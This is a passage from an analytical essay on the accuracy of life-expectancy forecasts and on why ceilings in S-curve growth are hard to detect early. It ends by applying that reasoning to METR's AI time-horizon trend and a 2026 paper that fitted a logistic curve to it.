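If k falls by 1 a year, and b is 0.03 for infants and 0.01 for people of 70, infant death rates fall by about 3% a year and those at 70 by about 1%. Even if these rates of decline stay constant, life expectancy rises more and more slowly, because once few children die, the gains have to come from old people, who have fewer years ahead of them. Lee and Carter found that k fell in a nearly straight line from 1900 to 1989, despite the arrival of antibiotics and the start of the AIDS epidemic, while American life expectancy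 rose more and more slowly.

The Lee-Carter method gives lower forecasts than extending life expectancy in a straight line, but higher ones than the official approach. In Waldron's comparison, the Trustees forecast a life expectancy of 82.7 years in 2070 for both sexes combined. A Lee-Carter forecast by Lee and Timothy Miller gave 86.2 for 2075. Oeppen and Vaupel's straight line implied between 92.5 and 101.5 for American women in 2070.

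In 2001 Lee and Miller backtested the undamped method on life expectancy in 1998, with starting years from 1945 onwards. Its forecasts tended to be too low, but every one was within two years of the actual figure. The Trustees' forecasts since 1950, which assumed slower gains, had also been too low on average, and by more.

This test calls for some caution because one of the method's inventors ran it with hindsight. GAD ran its own comparison and found that its existing method, extrapolation with a target, beat a variant of Lee-Carter. GAD's method better accounted for British people born between 1925 and 1945, whose death rates had fallen unusually fast at every stage of life. Lee-Carter lets death rates change at a different pace for each age, but it has no term for differences between generations.

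Extrapolation also depends on the choice of base period. The yearly changes in k add up to the difference between its first and last values, so their average depends only on those two years. Bohk-Ewald and Rau (2017), in *Probabilistic mortality forecasting with varying age-specific survival improvements*, describe how the life expectancy of Danish women almost stagnated in the 1980s and early 1990s and then rose again. Extending the stagnation would have made the forecast much too low. They suggest letting the Danish trend converge to that of Swedish women, who had fared better, but this requires the forecaster to anticipate the recovery.

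Later methods have reduced the errors somewhat. *Future life expectancy in 35 industrialised countries* (Kontis, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) averaged 21 models, giving more weight to those that best predicted withheld data. In backtests over 22 years, the combined forecast was off by an average of 0.68 years for women and 1.09 for men, compared with 1.00 and 1.39 for the best single model.

### Japan, Denmark and Finland

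The gap between official and trend forecasts of life expectancy was widest for Japan. Lee reports that Lee-Carter forecasts for 2050 exceeded the official ones by two to four years in the large industrial countries generally, and by eight or nine years in Japan. Waldron reports that the same researchers forecast 82.9 years for the United States and expected Japan to be eight years higher. This implies that they forecast about 91 years for Japan, and that the official forecast was 82 or 83.

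Japan's life expectancy reached about 83 by 2017 at the latest, well before 2050. Women's life expectancy was above 87 by 2017 and men's was already 78 in 2004, so the national figure would have been about 83 by 2017 even if men had gained only one more year. The forecast of 91 could still prove right or wrong. Kontis and colleagues estimate a 35% chance that Japanese women's life expectancy in 2030 will be no higher than in 2010.

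United Nations forecasters also expected gains in Japanese life expectancy to slow. Oeppen and Vaupel plotted the UN's 1986, 1999 and 2001 projections for Japanese women against the trend in record life expectancy, and welcomed the radical change between the last two.

Waldron reports that around 2000 the statistical offices of Denmark and Finland both expected life expectancy to stop rising in 2010. Life expectancy kept rising in both countries after that date. The Danish office also assumed that nobody would live to 109, and the German office assumed that nobody aged 98 would survive another year.

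Such assumptions about the highest ages have little effect on forecasts of life expectancy at birth but a large effect on forecasts of the number of very old people. In industrialised countries, forecasts of the number of women aged 85 and over were often at least 15% too low after only 15 years (Keilman, 1998).

### Forecasts made around 2010

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) compared its life expectancy projections since 1971 with later outcomes and found that after 20 years they were on average 2.5 years too low for men and 1.5 years too low for women. Projections made after 2010 have been too high, but the 20-year average doesn't include them because they are less than 20 years old.

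GAD says in *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026) that gains in life expectancy slowed markedly from around 2011 and that forecasts became too optimistic even before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, calculates that the 2012-based projection showed life expectancy rising by 0.18 years annually until 2047, which would have added about 1.8 years by 2022. Men's life expectancy in 2022 was 79.0, roughly the same as in 2012 (ONS, 2025). The projection was almost two years too high for men after ten years, although the pandemic accounts for part of the error.

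The forecasters were still damping, and since 2010 they had done it by making the rate of improvement converge to 1.2% a year. This slows a forecast only while current improvement is faster than 1.2%. If death rates are falling by 0.6% a year, convergence speeds the forecast up and adds about 0.9 years of life over 25 years. According to GAD's *2022-based population projections*, improvement had been below 1.2% for more than ten years when ONS lowered the long-term rate to 1.1%.

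These small changes have large effects on distant forecasts. Healthcare Management's *ONS lowers life expectancy projections* reports that ONS now expects girls born in 2023 to live to 90.0 on average and boys to 86.7. Both figures are more than five years below the 2010 projections. It is too early to measure the error in either forecast, since most of those children should still be alive in 2100.

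SMF suggests that ONS would do better to assume no further gains. That assumption would have worked well over the past decade. It would also have seemed sensible in the United States in 1968, after older men's death rates had risen over the previous fourteen years, but it would have been wrong.

For the United States, the comparison by Kashin and colleagues ends in 2010, so it doesn't test forecasts made around then against a slowdown. Those forecasts started too low, which gave them some protection against becoming too high. The Trustees' 2004 forecast had life expectancy rising from 76.9 years in 2000 to 79.5 in 2030, or just under 0.09 years annually. At that pace, a forecast that started 0.6 to 0.8 years too low would have taken seven to nine years to become too high, even if life expectancy had stopped rising completely.

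The errors below are in years of life expectancy at birth, except where the entry describes them in words.

| Forecast | Method | Period | Men | Women | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | Mostly slow base periods, extended | Made 1952–1978, for 2000 | −2.6 to −5.0 | −1.4 to −3.9 | Too low |
| US Social Security | Fast base period at first, then damping by cause | Made 1980–2000, for 2000 | −0.1 to −1.8 | +0.2 to +1.8 | Men too low, women too high |
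| Lee and Miller's backtest | Lee-Carter, no damping | Started from 1945 onwards, for 1998 | Within 2 (both sexes) | Within 2 (both sexes) | Mostly too low |
| Kontis and colleagues' backtest | Average of 21 models | 22 years ahead | 1.09 | 0.68 | Average size only |
| Japanese government | Official projection, around 2000 | For 2050 | Level reached by about 2017 (both sexes) | Level reached by about 2017 (both sexes) | Too low |
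| Denmark and Finland | No gains after 2010 | Made around 2000 | Gains continued | Gains continued | Too low on later gains |
| UK official | Extrapolation with a target | 20 years ahead, since 1971 | −2.5 on average | −1.5 on average | Too low |
| UK official | Improvement converging to 1.2% a year | 2012-based, for 2022 | Almost +2 | Size not calculated here | Too high |

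## Did the straight line in record life expectancy hold?

Record life expectancy kept rising after Oeppen and Vaupel published their straight line in 2002, but it fell below the line. By 2019 the figure for Japanese women was 1.8 years below it, and by 2025 the gap was 3.3 years. A closer look at the older data also showed that the rise had sped up once and slowed down once between 1840 and 2000.

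### Four segments and their drivers

Vallin and Meslé (2009), in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, reconstructed record life expectancy from 1750 to 2005. They compared the top country with the runner-up to find countries that seemed to lead only because of bad data. Among so many countries, one is unlikely to be far ahead of all the others, so a wide gap suggests an error. They report that wide gaps appeared only three times, in favour of Norway, New Zealand and, recently, Japan.

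The two demographers left out Norway's figures before 1866 because the country had not registered all its deaths. They dropped the New Zealand series altogether because it excluded Māori and covered a small number of women. Most of these women were emigrants from Europe, and people healthy enough to make that journey aren't a fair sample of a nation. The demographers found no major problem with the Japanese data.

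What remained was a line in four pieces.

| Period | Gain per year (years) | r² | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1790 | 0.005 | 0.00 | No lasting progress |
| 1790–1885 | 0.117 | 0.78 | First successes against famine and infection |
| 1886–1960 | 0.324 | 0.98 | Immunisation and antibiotics, after Pasteur's work on germs |
| 1960–2005 | 0.227 | 0.99 | Fewer deaths from heart disease and stroke |

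In 2012, together with Carlo Giovanni Camarda, they confirmed that the changes of slope were statistically significant.

The 160 years that Oeppen and Vaupel studied include 45 years of the second segment, 75 of the third and 40 of the fourth. Weighting the three slopes by these lengths gives 0.242 years per year, almost the same as their 0.243. Their slope was an accurate average of a slow period, a very fast one and a middling one, but the pace in 2002 was already slightly below it.

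Extending any one segment past its end would have produced a poor forecast. The second segment, continued from 1885, gives a record of about 60 years in 1960, which is about 15 years too low because the actual record was about 75. The third segment, continued from 1960, gives 89.2 years in 2000, which is 4.6 years too high because the actual record was 84.6.

In 1952, Bourgeois-Pichat put the limit on women's life expectancy at 78.2 years, assuming that most deaths from heart disease were unavoidable. Meslé and Vallin have argued that the 1960s seemed to confirm this limit. The record was within about three years of it, reducing deaths from infections could add little more, and progress was slowing as he would have expected. Then falling deaths from heart disease brought further gains, and Icelandic women reached his limit in 1975.

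Vallin and Meslé say this cardiovascular revolution was hardly predictable before the mid-1970s. A forecaster in 1965 could have seen that the old source of improvement was nearly used up, and would have been right to expect slower gains but wrong to assume that nothing else could take over.

### The 2002 extrapolation, scored

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2019* put women's life expectancy at 84.60 years in 2000 and 87.45 in 2019. Adding 0.243 years annually to the 2000 figure gives 89.2 for 2019, which is 1.8 years too high. The same line gives 90.7 for 2025, which is 3.3 years above the ministry's latest figure of 87.33.

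Women in Hong Kong have an even higher life expectancy, 88.13 years in 2019 and 88.73 in 2025. If Hong Kong is included, the errors shrink to +1.1 and +1.9. Vallin and Meslé exclude it, partly because it is almost entirely one city, whereas national figures combine urban and rural areas.

Japan's 2025 figure also reflects the effects of the pandemic. Jiji Press' *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025* notes that life expectancy there fell in 2021 and 2022. 2019 is a fairer year than 2025 for judging the trend, although a pension fund's payments depend on how long people actually live, including any effects of the pandemic.

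The table compares the line with other forecasts from around the same time. Errors are in years, and outcomes are for Japan unless the row names Hong Kong. The last two rows average the figures for men and women and assume the forecast gains were spread evenly up to 2050.

| Forecast | Error in 2019 | Error in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Record line, 0.243 a year, women | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| Same line, against Hong Kong | +1.1 | +1.9 |
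| Segment since 1960, 0.227 a year, women | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| No gains after 2000, women | −2.9 | −2.7 |
| Lee-Carter, about 91 in 2050, both sexes | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Japanese government, 82 or 83 in 2050, both sexes | −2.6 to −3.0 | −2.3 to −2.8 |

In 2019 the straight line was closer than the government's forecast, but by 2025 it was further off. The Lee-Carter forecast was the closest in both years, though its true errors were probably somewhat larger than the table shows, because that method forecasts the biggest gains in the earliest years.

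Using the right segment would have removed only a sixth of the line's error, since the difference between 0.243 and 0.227 adds up to 0.3 years by 2019. The rest of the error came from a slowdown that started around the time the forecast appeared. In *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues (2021) found that the record rose by 0.23 years annually from 1960 to 2009 and by 0.15 from 2009 to 2019. If that slower pace continued, the record would still reach 99.4 by 2100. Oeppen and Vaupel had expected it to reach 100 around 2060, so the slowdown would delay that by about forty years, but it doesn't imply a maximum.

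American official forecasts from the period look much better than Japan's. The Social Security Trustees' 2004 forecast implied a life expectancy of about 79.0 years in 2024, assuming even gains through 2030. Actual life expectancy that year averaged 79.0, with 76.5 for men and 81.4 for women. The forecast had been too low in 2010, but US life expectancy then stagnated. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, report that earlier studies attribute the stagnation mainly to rising deaths from drugs and a failure to reduce deaths from heart disease.

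The 85-year ceiling that Olshansky's group proposed in 2001 for men and women combined has also held up better than its reputation suggests. Japan's life expectancy, as a simple average of the two sexes, was 84.3 in 2025, and no country in the ministry's international comparison was higher. Hong Kong, which the ministry lists separately, was at 86.0.

Around 2016, Vallin and Meslé, who were critics of the straight line, extended each country's trend from the previous ten years and predicted that South Korean women would overtake Japanese women in life expectancy in 2018. South Korean women were still 1.6 years behind that year. They had been catching up fast from a lower level, but their gains had already begun to slow when the forecast was made public.

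### Slower gains from one cohort to the next

By the 2020s most researchers accepted that gains had slowed, and the debate had shifted to how long the slowdown would last. Olshansky and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with data for 1990 to 2019 from the eight countries where life expectancy was highest in 2019. According to Bonnet and colleagues, they found that gains had declined considerably over the three decades and that radical life extension was implausible in this century. Choosing countries by their life expectancy in 2019 favours those with good recent gains, so the choice probably doesn't explain the slowdown. The claim about the rest of the century is less secure because it requires that no new source of gains appears in 75 years.

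Period life expectancy fell during the wars and epidemics of the early twentieth century, yet the people who lived through them still outlived earlier generations by a growing margin. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) therefore follows women by year of birth in 23 high-income countries. For those born between 1900 and 1938, cohort life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

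Many people born after 1938 are still alive, so the researchers used six methods to forecast how long cohorts born up to 2000 will live. All six gave slower gains in life expectancy, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, or 37% to 52% below the earlier pace. No cohort had a predicted life expectancy of 100. In the median country, the pace fell from 0.48 to between 0.20 and 0.27.

Such forecasts have often been too low, as the backtests of Lee-Carter showed, and a method that is biased downward would forecast a slowdown even if none were coming. To check for this bias, the team applied the methods to women born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans it already knew. It then compared the average size of the errors with the gap between the new forecasts and the old straight line for the first twenty cohorts after 1938.

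| Method | Forecast gain per birth year | Average error, born 1919–1938 (years) | Distance from the line, born 1939–1958 (years) | Error as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-Splines | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2.75 | 13% |
| C-STAD | 0.28 | 0.92 | 2.98 | 31% |
| Lee-Carter | 0.27 | 2.37 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Compositional data analysis | 0.24 | 2.06 | 2.85 | 72% |
| UN projections, 2024 | 0.23 | – | 4.31 | – |
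| Linear Lee-Carter, by cohort | 0.22 | 1.53 | 3.62 | 42% |

The agreement of six methods is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Lee-Carter was as far off for the later cohorts as for the earlier ones, bias could account for four-fifths of the slowdown it predicts. CP-Splines, which smooths death rates across ages and years, is much more convincing because it showed no consistent bias in the check and its forecast was still well below the line. The check could not include the UN projections, and its results for C-STAD were very imprecise.

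The team also asked what would happen if future death rates fell twice as fast as CP-Splines predicted. In Switzerland, often the leading country in the forecasts, the average gain in life expectancy rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year. That is still below the earlier gains of 0.46 for the record and 0.52 for Switzerland.

### Regions that still gain

The most hopeful evidence comes from Bonnet and colleagues, who divided 13 Western European countries into 450 regions and followed them from 1992 to 2019. They compared the top and bottom tenths of regions by life expectancy in each year. Meslé and Camarda, who also worked on the cohort forecasts, were among the study's authors, so the contrast with the gloomier results doesn't come from a rival group of researchers.

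| Gain per year, in days | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, highest tenth | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Women, lowest tenth | 94 | 75 | 39 |
| Men, highest tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Men, lowest tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 |

Gains in life expectancy fell by more than half in the regions where it was lowest but held up much better where it was highest. The researchers conclude that human life expectancy has not yet reached its limits. Under Kannisto's test, if it were nearing a biological maximum, gains should have slowed first in the regions closest to that maximum.

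The figures support that conclusion better than they support the old line. Oeppen and Vaupel's lines rise by 89 days a year for women and 81 for men. In the 2010s, men in the leading regions nearly kept up with that pace, but women gained half as many days a year as their line implies, a third fewer than in the decade before.

The regions in the top tenth also change, and those that led in the early 1990s did slow down. Re-ranking is reasonable, since record life expectancy works the same way, but small areas are more prone to selection effects than countries. Western inner London rose from 132nd to first for men between 2005 and 2019, while high-skill industries concentrated in the big cities. Healthier, richer people moving in can raise a district's life expectancy without anyone living longer, much as emigration inflated New Zealand's early figures.

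The evidence from Japan's regions is less encouraging. Spijker and colleagues found that women's life expectancy in the best Japanese region rose by only 0.13 years a year between 1990 and 2019. The best region's lead over the best country shrank from 2.6 years to 0.7.

### The ages at which people stopped dying

A rise in life expectancy at birth is the sum of gains at every age, and deaths approach zero at some ages before others. Andrade and colleagues broke down the change in life expectancy from one birth year to the next by age to see where the slowdown came from. These are their figures for Switzerland, in years of life gained per birth year.

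| Age | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000 | Share of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 5 to 20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 16% |
| 20 to 40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 40 to 60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 5% |
| All ages | 0.52 | 0.20 | 100% |

More than half of the slowdown came from children under five, and 70% came from people under 20. This is the strongest part of the case because everyone in the study had already passed 20. These figures therefore come from observed deaths, not from any forecasting method, and faster medical progress from now on can't change them.

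Japan's life table for 2019 shows how little life expectancy could still gain from preventing deaths at young ages. Girls had a life expectancy of 87.45 years at birth, and those who reached five could expect to live to 87.66. Preventing every death before the age of five would therefore add 0.21 years, which is less than Oeppen and Vaupel's line rises in one year. Preventing every death before 65 would add 2.2 years, which is as much as the line rises in nine years.

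Later gains also require preventing more deaths. Under the same death rates, saving a newborn girl adds about 87 years of life and saving a 75-year-old woman adds 16, so it takes at least five lives saved at 75 to raise life expectancy as much as one saved at birth.

Life expectancy won't rise as fast as it did in the early twentieth century, because so few children now die. But child deaths were already rare by 2005, so they don't explain why gains in Western Europe slowed after that. Bonnet and colleagues trace that slowdown mainly to ages 55 to 74. Women's risk of dying between those ages fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7% a year in the 2010s, while the annual decline for men slowed from 2.0% to 1.2%. The study found no such slowdown at ages 35 to 54 or 75 to 84. Women in western Germany took up smoking later than women elsewhere, which probably explains some of the slowdown.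 In most of the leading regions, including northern Italy and Switzerland, the risk at 55 to 74 kept falling steadily. Many people still die at those ages, so there is room for progress to resume.

The slowdown was foreseeable from the age breakdown. In 2009, when the record since 1960 still fitted a straight line almost perfectly, Vallin and Meslé wrote that progress would very likely slow without a new breakthrough, because the remaining gains had to come at older and older ages. Over the following decade, the record's rate of increase fell by about a third.

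But the notice can come very early. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2024* show, for each year, the share of women who would survive to various ages if that year's death rates persisted.

| Year | Life expectancy, women | Reach 40 | Reach 65 | Reach 90 | Gain per year over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 74.66 | 96.1% | 82.6% | 8.6% | 0.41 |
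| 1980 | 78.76 | 97.6% | 88.5% | 16.0% | 0.31 |
| 1990 | 81.90 | 98.3% | 91.3% | 26.3% | 0.27 |
| 2000 | 84.60 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 38.8% | 0.17 |
| 2010 | 86.30 | 98.8% | 93.6% | 46.2% | 0.14 |

By 1980, deaths among young people had almost disappeared from the Japanese figures. Life expectancy still rose by nearly 0.3 years annually for another two decades, faster than the record line, because far more women were living to 90. A forecaster who saw this age pattern in 1980 and assumed much slower gains from then on would have made forecasts that were too low for twenty years.

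## Why is a ceiling so hard to see in the data before it arrives?

In Japan, the ages at which people died pointed to a slowdown in life expectancy growth decades before it happened. Forecasters who have only the growth curve usually get less warning, for reasons that follow from the equation of an S-curve.

### The logistic equation

A quantity y that follows a logistic curve has, at time t, the value

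y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))).

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when y is exactly half of K. Well before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than 1 that the 1 hardly matters. The curve is then close to

y ≈ K exp(r(t − t₀)) = K exp(−rt₀) × exp(rt),

which is plain exponential growth at the rate r. Early data therefore fix r and the starting level K exp(−rt₀), but not K itself. Raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point later by 2.3/r leaves the starting level unchanged.

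On a logistic curve with a growth rate of r = 1 and a starting level of 1, the inflection point comes at t = 4.6 if the ceiling is 100 and at t = 6.9 if the ceiling is 1,000.

| Time | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 35 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 287 | 403 |
| 8 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

Although one ceiling is ten times the other, the curves differ by less than 7% at t = 2, a gap that ordinary measurement noise would hide. By t = 6 the curves are easy to tell apart, but the lower one has already covered 80% of the distance to its ceiling.

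A logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows by the same percentage as it has reached of its ceiling. At 7% of the ceiling it is 7% below the exponential, and at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the confidence interval for one AI model's time horizon often spans a factor of two in both directions. A single model's result could therefore hardly reveal a ceiling before the inflection point.

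A series of models contains more information than a single model does, but the growth rate changes slowly too. At a tenth of the ceiling it would have fallen by 10%, lengthening a doubling time of 207 days to 230. That is still inside the confidence interval that Kwa and colleagues gave for their trend, and the inflection point would be less than two years away.

Noise also makes estimates of the ceiling unstable. Suppose the true ceiling is 1,000 and a forecaster has readings at t = 0, 2 and 4. Three exact readings are enough to solve for K, r and t₀. If the last reading is 10% too low, the calculated ceiling is 259 and the inflection point is at 5.5 instead of 6.9. If it is 10% too high, no logistic curve passes through the three points. A forecaster determined to draw an S-curve will tend to report the first kind of result and discard the second, which may partly explain why published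 S-curves so often flatten too soon.

### S-curves fitted too early

In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that forecasts from logistic and similar curves tend to be poor unless the data already cover both sides of the inflection point. They split the process into a growth term and a damping term, which reduces growth as the ceiling gets closer. Early data contain a lot of information about growth and almost none about damping. After the inflection point, new data help to estimate the ceiling but add little information about the initial growth rate.

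The group simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves to the case numbers at successive dates. The estimated inflection point kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the epidemic reached its real one. Early estimates of a ceiling also tend towards twice the current level, which is the same error, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection point.

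In *Forecasting s-curves is hard* (2020), Crozier tested curve fitting under favorable conditions, using points from a known logistic curve with random errors added. Even with more than 40 points, when growth had become roughly linear, the best-fitting curve was wrong, and it became right only once the points began to level off. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a study that ran 35,000 such fits to work out how uncertain each parameter is. The review also warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse.

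Real forecasts have failed in the same direction. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, but Sandberg and colleagues found production still increasing in 2021. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher. Astral Codex Ten adds the example of solar power, where forecasters predicted every year that installations would level off, but installations kept growing at the same rate. These examples were all chosen because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often S-curves fail. The simulations are better evidence because they don't depend on which examples somebody remembered.

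More precise data would not always help. In a logistic curve, damping grows in proportion to the level already reached, but a real process might grow at full speed until it is halfway to its ceiling and then begin to slow. Sandberg and colleagues show that, for such a process, curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide exactly until the one with the lowest ceiling is halfway to it, so they would be indistinguishable before that point even with infinitely many perfect measurements. In another of their simulations, two epidemics with different levels of immunity and incubation periods have the same case counts for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

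Knowing about the underlying process does help. In one test, the group estimated a curve's ceiling from five noisy points before its inflection point. The true ceiling was 1, and over 500 repetitions the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Both results look slightly better than they should because the calculation began by treating every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely, a range centred on the right answer.

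### A logistic curve for AI time horizons

METR says it does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because their growth has shown no sign of slowing and because small differences in the data would yield very different ceilings. The first reason is weak by itself, since logistic growth also shows no sign of slowing well before its inflection point. The second is the problem Sandberg and colleagues describe.

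In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the date of their preprint. Kwa and colleagues, whose data ended earlier, had put the inflection point far in the future.

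Only three of the 15 models (Grok-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) came out after the curve's inflection point on 6 June 2025, so the evidence for a bend rests mostly on them. The curve also implies a low ceiling. It reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point and passes close to the recent models. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, released two months after that point, at 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

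Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base is what a language model can do without being trained to reason. Reasoning is the ability added by training models to work through a problem in steps, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. For models without that training, the reasoning term is zero. The two parts are multiplied because reasoning training is of little use without a strong base model. γ₁ and γ₂ come from the fit.

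If base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough keeps growth going.

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between a curve and the measured horizons. These errors are in-sample, meaning they were calculated on the same 15 models used to fit the curves.

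| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Two parts, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 |

The logistic curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18, the square roots of 27 and 340. The unit must be minutes, since no model in the data had a horizon near 18 hours.

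That comparison favours the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in raw time, whereas METR fits its line to logarithms. In raw time, the newest models have the most effect on the fit. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so a curve that puts it at 8 adds 16 to the sum of squared errors, while a curve that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by only 10% adds 188. On a logarithmic scale, the twofold miss on GPT-4 counts about 50 times as much as the 10% miss on GPT-5. A logistic curve fitted to raw time therefore mainly describes the models released since late 2024, and can be wrong by a large factor about the earlier ones while barely increasing the total error.

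Either a linear or a logarithmic scale can be correct, but a logistic curve has an inflection point only on the linear one. On a logarithmic scale, it bends downwards from the start. Logarithms still suit a quantity that has grown from seconds to hours, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses them for the same data.

The model with two exponential parts reduces to METR's exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have fitted about as well. Its error in the table is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks, not to the horizons. The errors therefore depend on the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve, so they can't show which shape is right.

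Extra parameters also make it easier to get a low in-sample error, and the single logistic curve has three parameters while METR's exponential has two. When METR compared ways of modelling how an AI model's success falls with task length, the version that predicted unseen tasks best gave every AI model the same slope, because the extra parameters from separate slopes mostly added noise.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call the comparison of errors unfair and describe continued exponential growth as plausible. They say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one. But their abstract states that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and their conclusion calls progress "plateauing or possibly linear". The conference version, *Position*, replaces the question in the title with the statement "AI Capabilities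 Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

### The models released afterwards

METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, but Ge and colleagues' data did not include it. The estimate was almost five hours, already slightly above the ceiling that their logistic curve implies, although its wide confidence interval extended well below that ceiling.

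On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is above the implied ceiling of four and a half hours. METR had also switched to a larger set of tasks, so some of the jump may come from the change in measurement. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, and other reasonable ways of fitting the success rates lowered it by up to 35%. Neither change alone brings it down to the ceiling.

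METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its set would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra also reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. This count doesn't depend on any fitted horizon.

METR's exponential was also too low. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and doubling that every 207 days gives less than 4 hours by late February. The Opus 4.6 result is strong evidence against the logistic curve's ceiling, but it doesn't show that the old doubling time was right.

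The two-part model left more room for growth and takes longer to test. If time horizons double every 207 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they reach about six hours on 3 July 2026, when the model starts to depart from METR's trend. By then both parts are past the midpoint of their curves, so neither can double again. Together they allow less than a fourfold gain, so the ceiling is below roughly 24 hours.

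*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that task length was still doubling every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement and can't be checked automatically. But progress had not levelled off on the kind of task that Ge and colleagues modelled.

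Ge and colleagues could still defend the two-part model by arguing that a new breakthrough arrived in 2026, since they made their forecast on the condition that none would. Both Dublin and Olshansky's group attached similar conditions to their limits on life expectancy. The defence would need independent evidence of a breakthrough, because otherwise any continued growth could be taken as proof of one.

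### Several S-curves in a row

The more lasting part of the paper is a mathematical result about technologies that arrive one after another. Ge and colleagues multiplied k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all k curves grow exponentially, so the product grows at k times the rate of a single curve. Each time a curve passes its inflection point, it stops contributing to growth, and the product's growth rate drops by the initial rate of one curve. After the last inflection point, the product is almost flat.

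The product looks exponential over any short stretch, but its growth rate falls throughout. With four curves, the growth rate drops from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and then 0, which shows up as a visible bend on a logarithmic chart. Time horizons have not followed this pattern, since their growth appears to have sped up after 2023.

The "1 +" in the two-part model gives a much steadier line than the product in the theorem. In the theorem, a technology that has barely started keeps the whole product near zero. With the "1 +", a technology has no effect until it arrives and then multiplies the existing capability. Suppose four technologies each eventually multiply capability by four, along logistic curves with r = 2 per year and inflection points in years 1, 3, 5 and 7.

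| Year | Capability | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | – |
| 1 | 2.6 | ×1.9 |
| 2 | 5.0 | ×1.9 |
| 3 | 10.4 | ×2.1 |
| 4 | 19.9 | ×1.9 |
| 5 | 41.6 | ×2.1 |
| 6 | 79.0 | ×1.9 |
| 7 | 157.8 | ×2.0 |
| 8 | 232.7 | ×1.5 |
| 9 | 252.5 | ×1.1 |
| 10 | 255.5 | ×1.0 |

In this example of successive technologies, capability roughly doubles every year for seven years and then almost stops growing within two. In year 7 it has reached 62% of its ceiling of 256, but its annual growth shows no sign of the ceiling. A single logistic curve at 62% of its ceiling would have lost 62% of its initial growth rate, so a ceiling can be much harder to see with successive technologies than with one.

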